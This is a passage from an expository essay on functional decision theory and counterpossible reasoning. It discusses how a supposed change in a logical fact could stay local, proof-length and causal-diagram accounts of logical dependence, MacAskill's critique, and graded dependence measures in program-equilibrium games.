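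For choosers who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek answers the worry about probabilities by allowing words to change their meaning. Someone who supposes that a sentence and its negation are both true may be using "not" in an unusual way. Her probabilities can still obey the usual rules when a theorist describes them with the ordinary "not". This makes the supposition coherent, but she also needs a way to choose among the many reinterpretations. Kocurek says that context determines which are reasonable.

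### How far does a change in a logical fact reach?

FDT would work best if a logical supposition could be *local*, changing the output of δ and its copies but nothing else in mathematics. Ordinary arithmetic doesn't keep a false supposition local. If 6,288 + 1,048 equaled both 7,336 and 7,337, subtracting 7,336 would give 0 = 1. Multiplying by a million would then give 0 = 1,000,000, so a full box would be worth the same as an empty one.

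One possible measure of logical distance is the length of a proof. A FairBot that checks proofs up to length k can't respond to facts about its opponent that take longer to prove, wherever the opponent is, so k works rather like the radius of a light cone. Unlike physical distance, though, proof length depends on which axioms one assumes. Adding an axiom can shorten a proof, or make a proof possible where there was none, as the extra axiom does for PrudentBot.

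Another approach represents mathematical facts as variables in a causal diagram. Soares and Fallenstein discuss one such approach, alongside one based on proof search, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If arrows run from δ's output to the act, the prediction and the twin's act, setting the output changes only those three and whatever follows from them. This is a clear form of locality, but someone has to draw the arrows. The equivalence of agent and agent2 doesn't settle whether one depends on the other or both depend on δ, just as Pearl's equations didn't determine which variable was the cause. Statistical methods can sometimes discover causal arrows, but Kocurek notes that we have no comparable methods for counterpossible dependencies. Other accounts rank impossible worlds by how similar they are to ours. Logicians are still working on counterpossible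 conditionals, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

Schwarz asks whether changing δ's answer to one problem should change its answers to others. Suppose δ recommends taking one box today and carrying an umbrella tomorrow. If δ is a table with a separate entry for each problem, we can change today's entry and leave tomorrow's alone. If it is a short program, a change that produces a different answer today may well produce a different answer tomorrow. A chooser could then reject an option because of what choosing it implied about an unrelated decision. The table and the program can compute the same function, so knowing the function isn't enough to determine which answers should stay fixed when one changes.

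A chooser might fully control exact copies of herself, with her control falling off sharply as the logical correlation weakens. Demski and Garrabrant mention this idea but ask how it would work. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that FDT leads to implausible discontinuities. Suppose a predictor replaces an accurate model of the chooser with a rough questionnaire that happens to be just as reliable. If the questionnaire doesn't count as computing δ, FDT switches from taking one box to taking both.

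Duclaux and colleagues propose a graded measure of dependence for a related problem. In their model, a program receives a probability distribution over the codes its opponent might have, instead of the code itself. If the distribution is the same for every opponent, the game is effectively an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If it always identifies the opponent exactly, the game is the one FairBot plays. In their experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. The measure is based on the information one program has about another, so it doesn't cover two copies that have no information about each other but still give the same answer.
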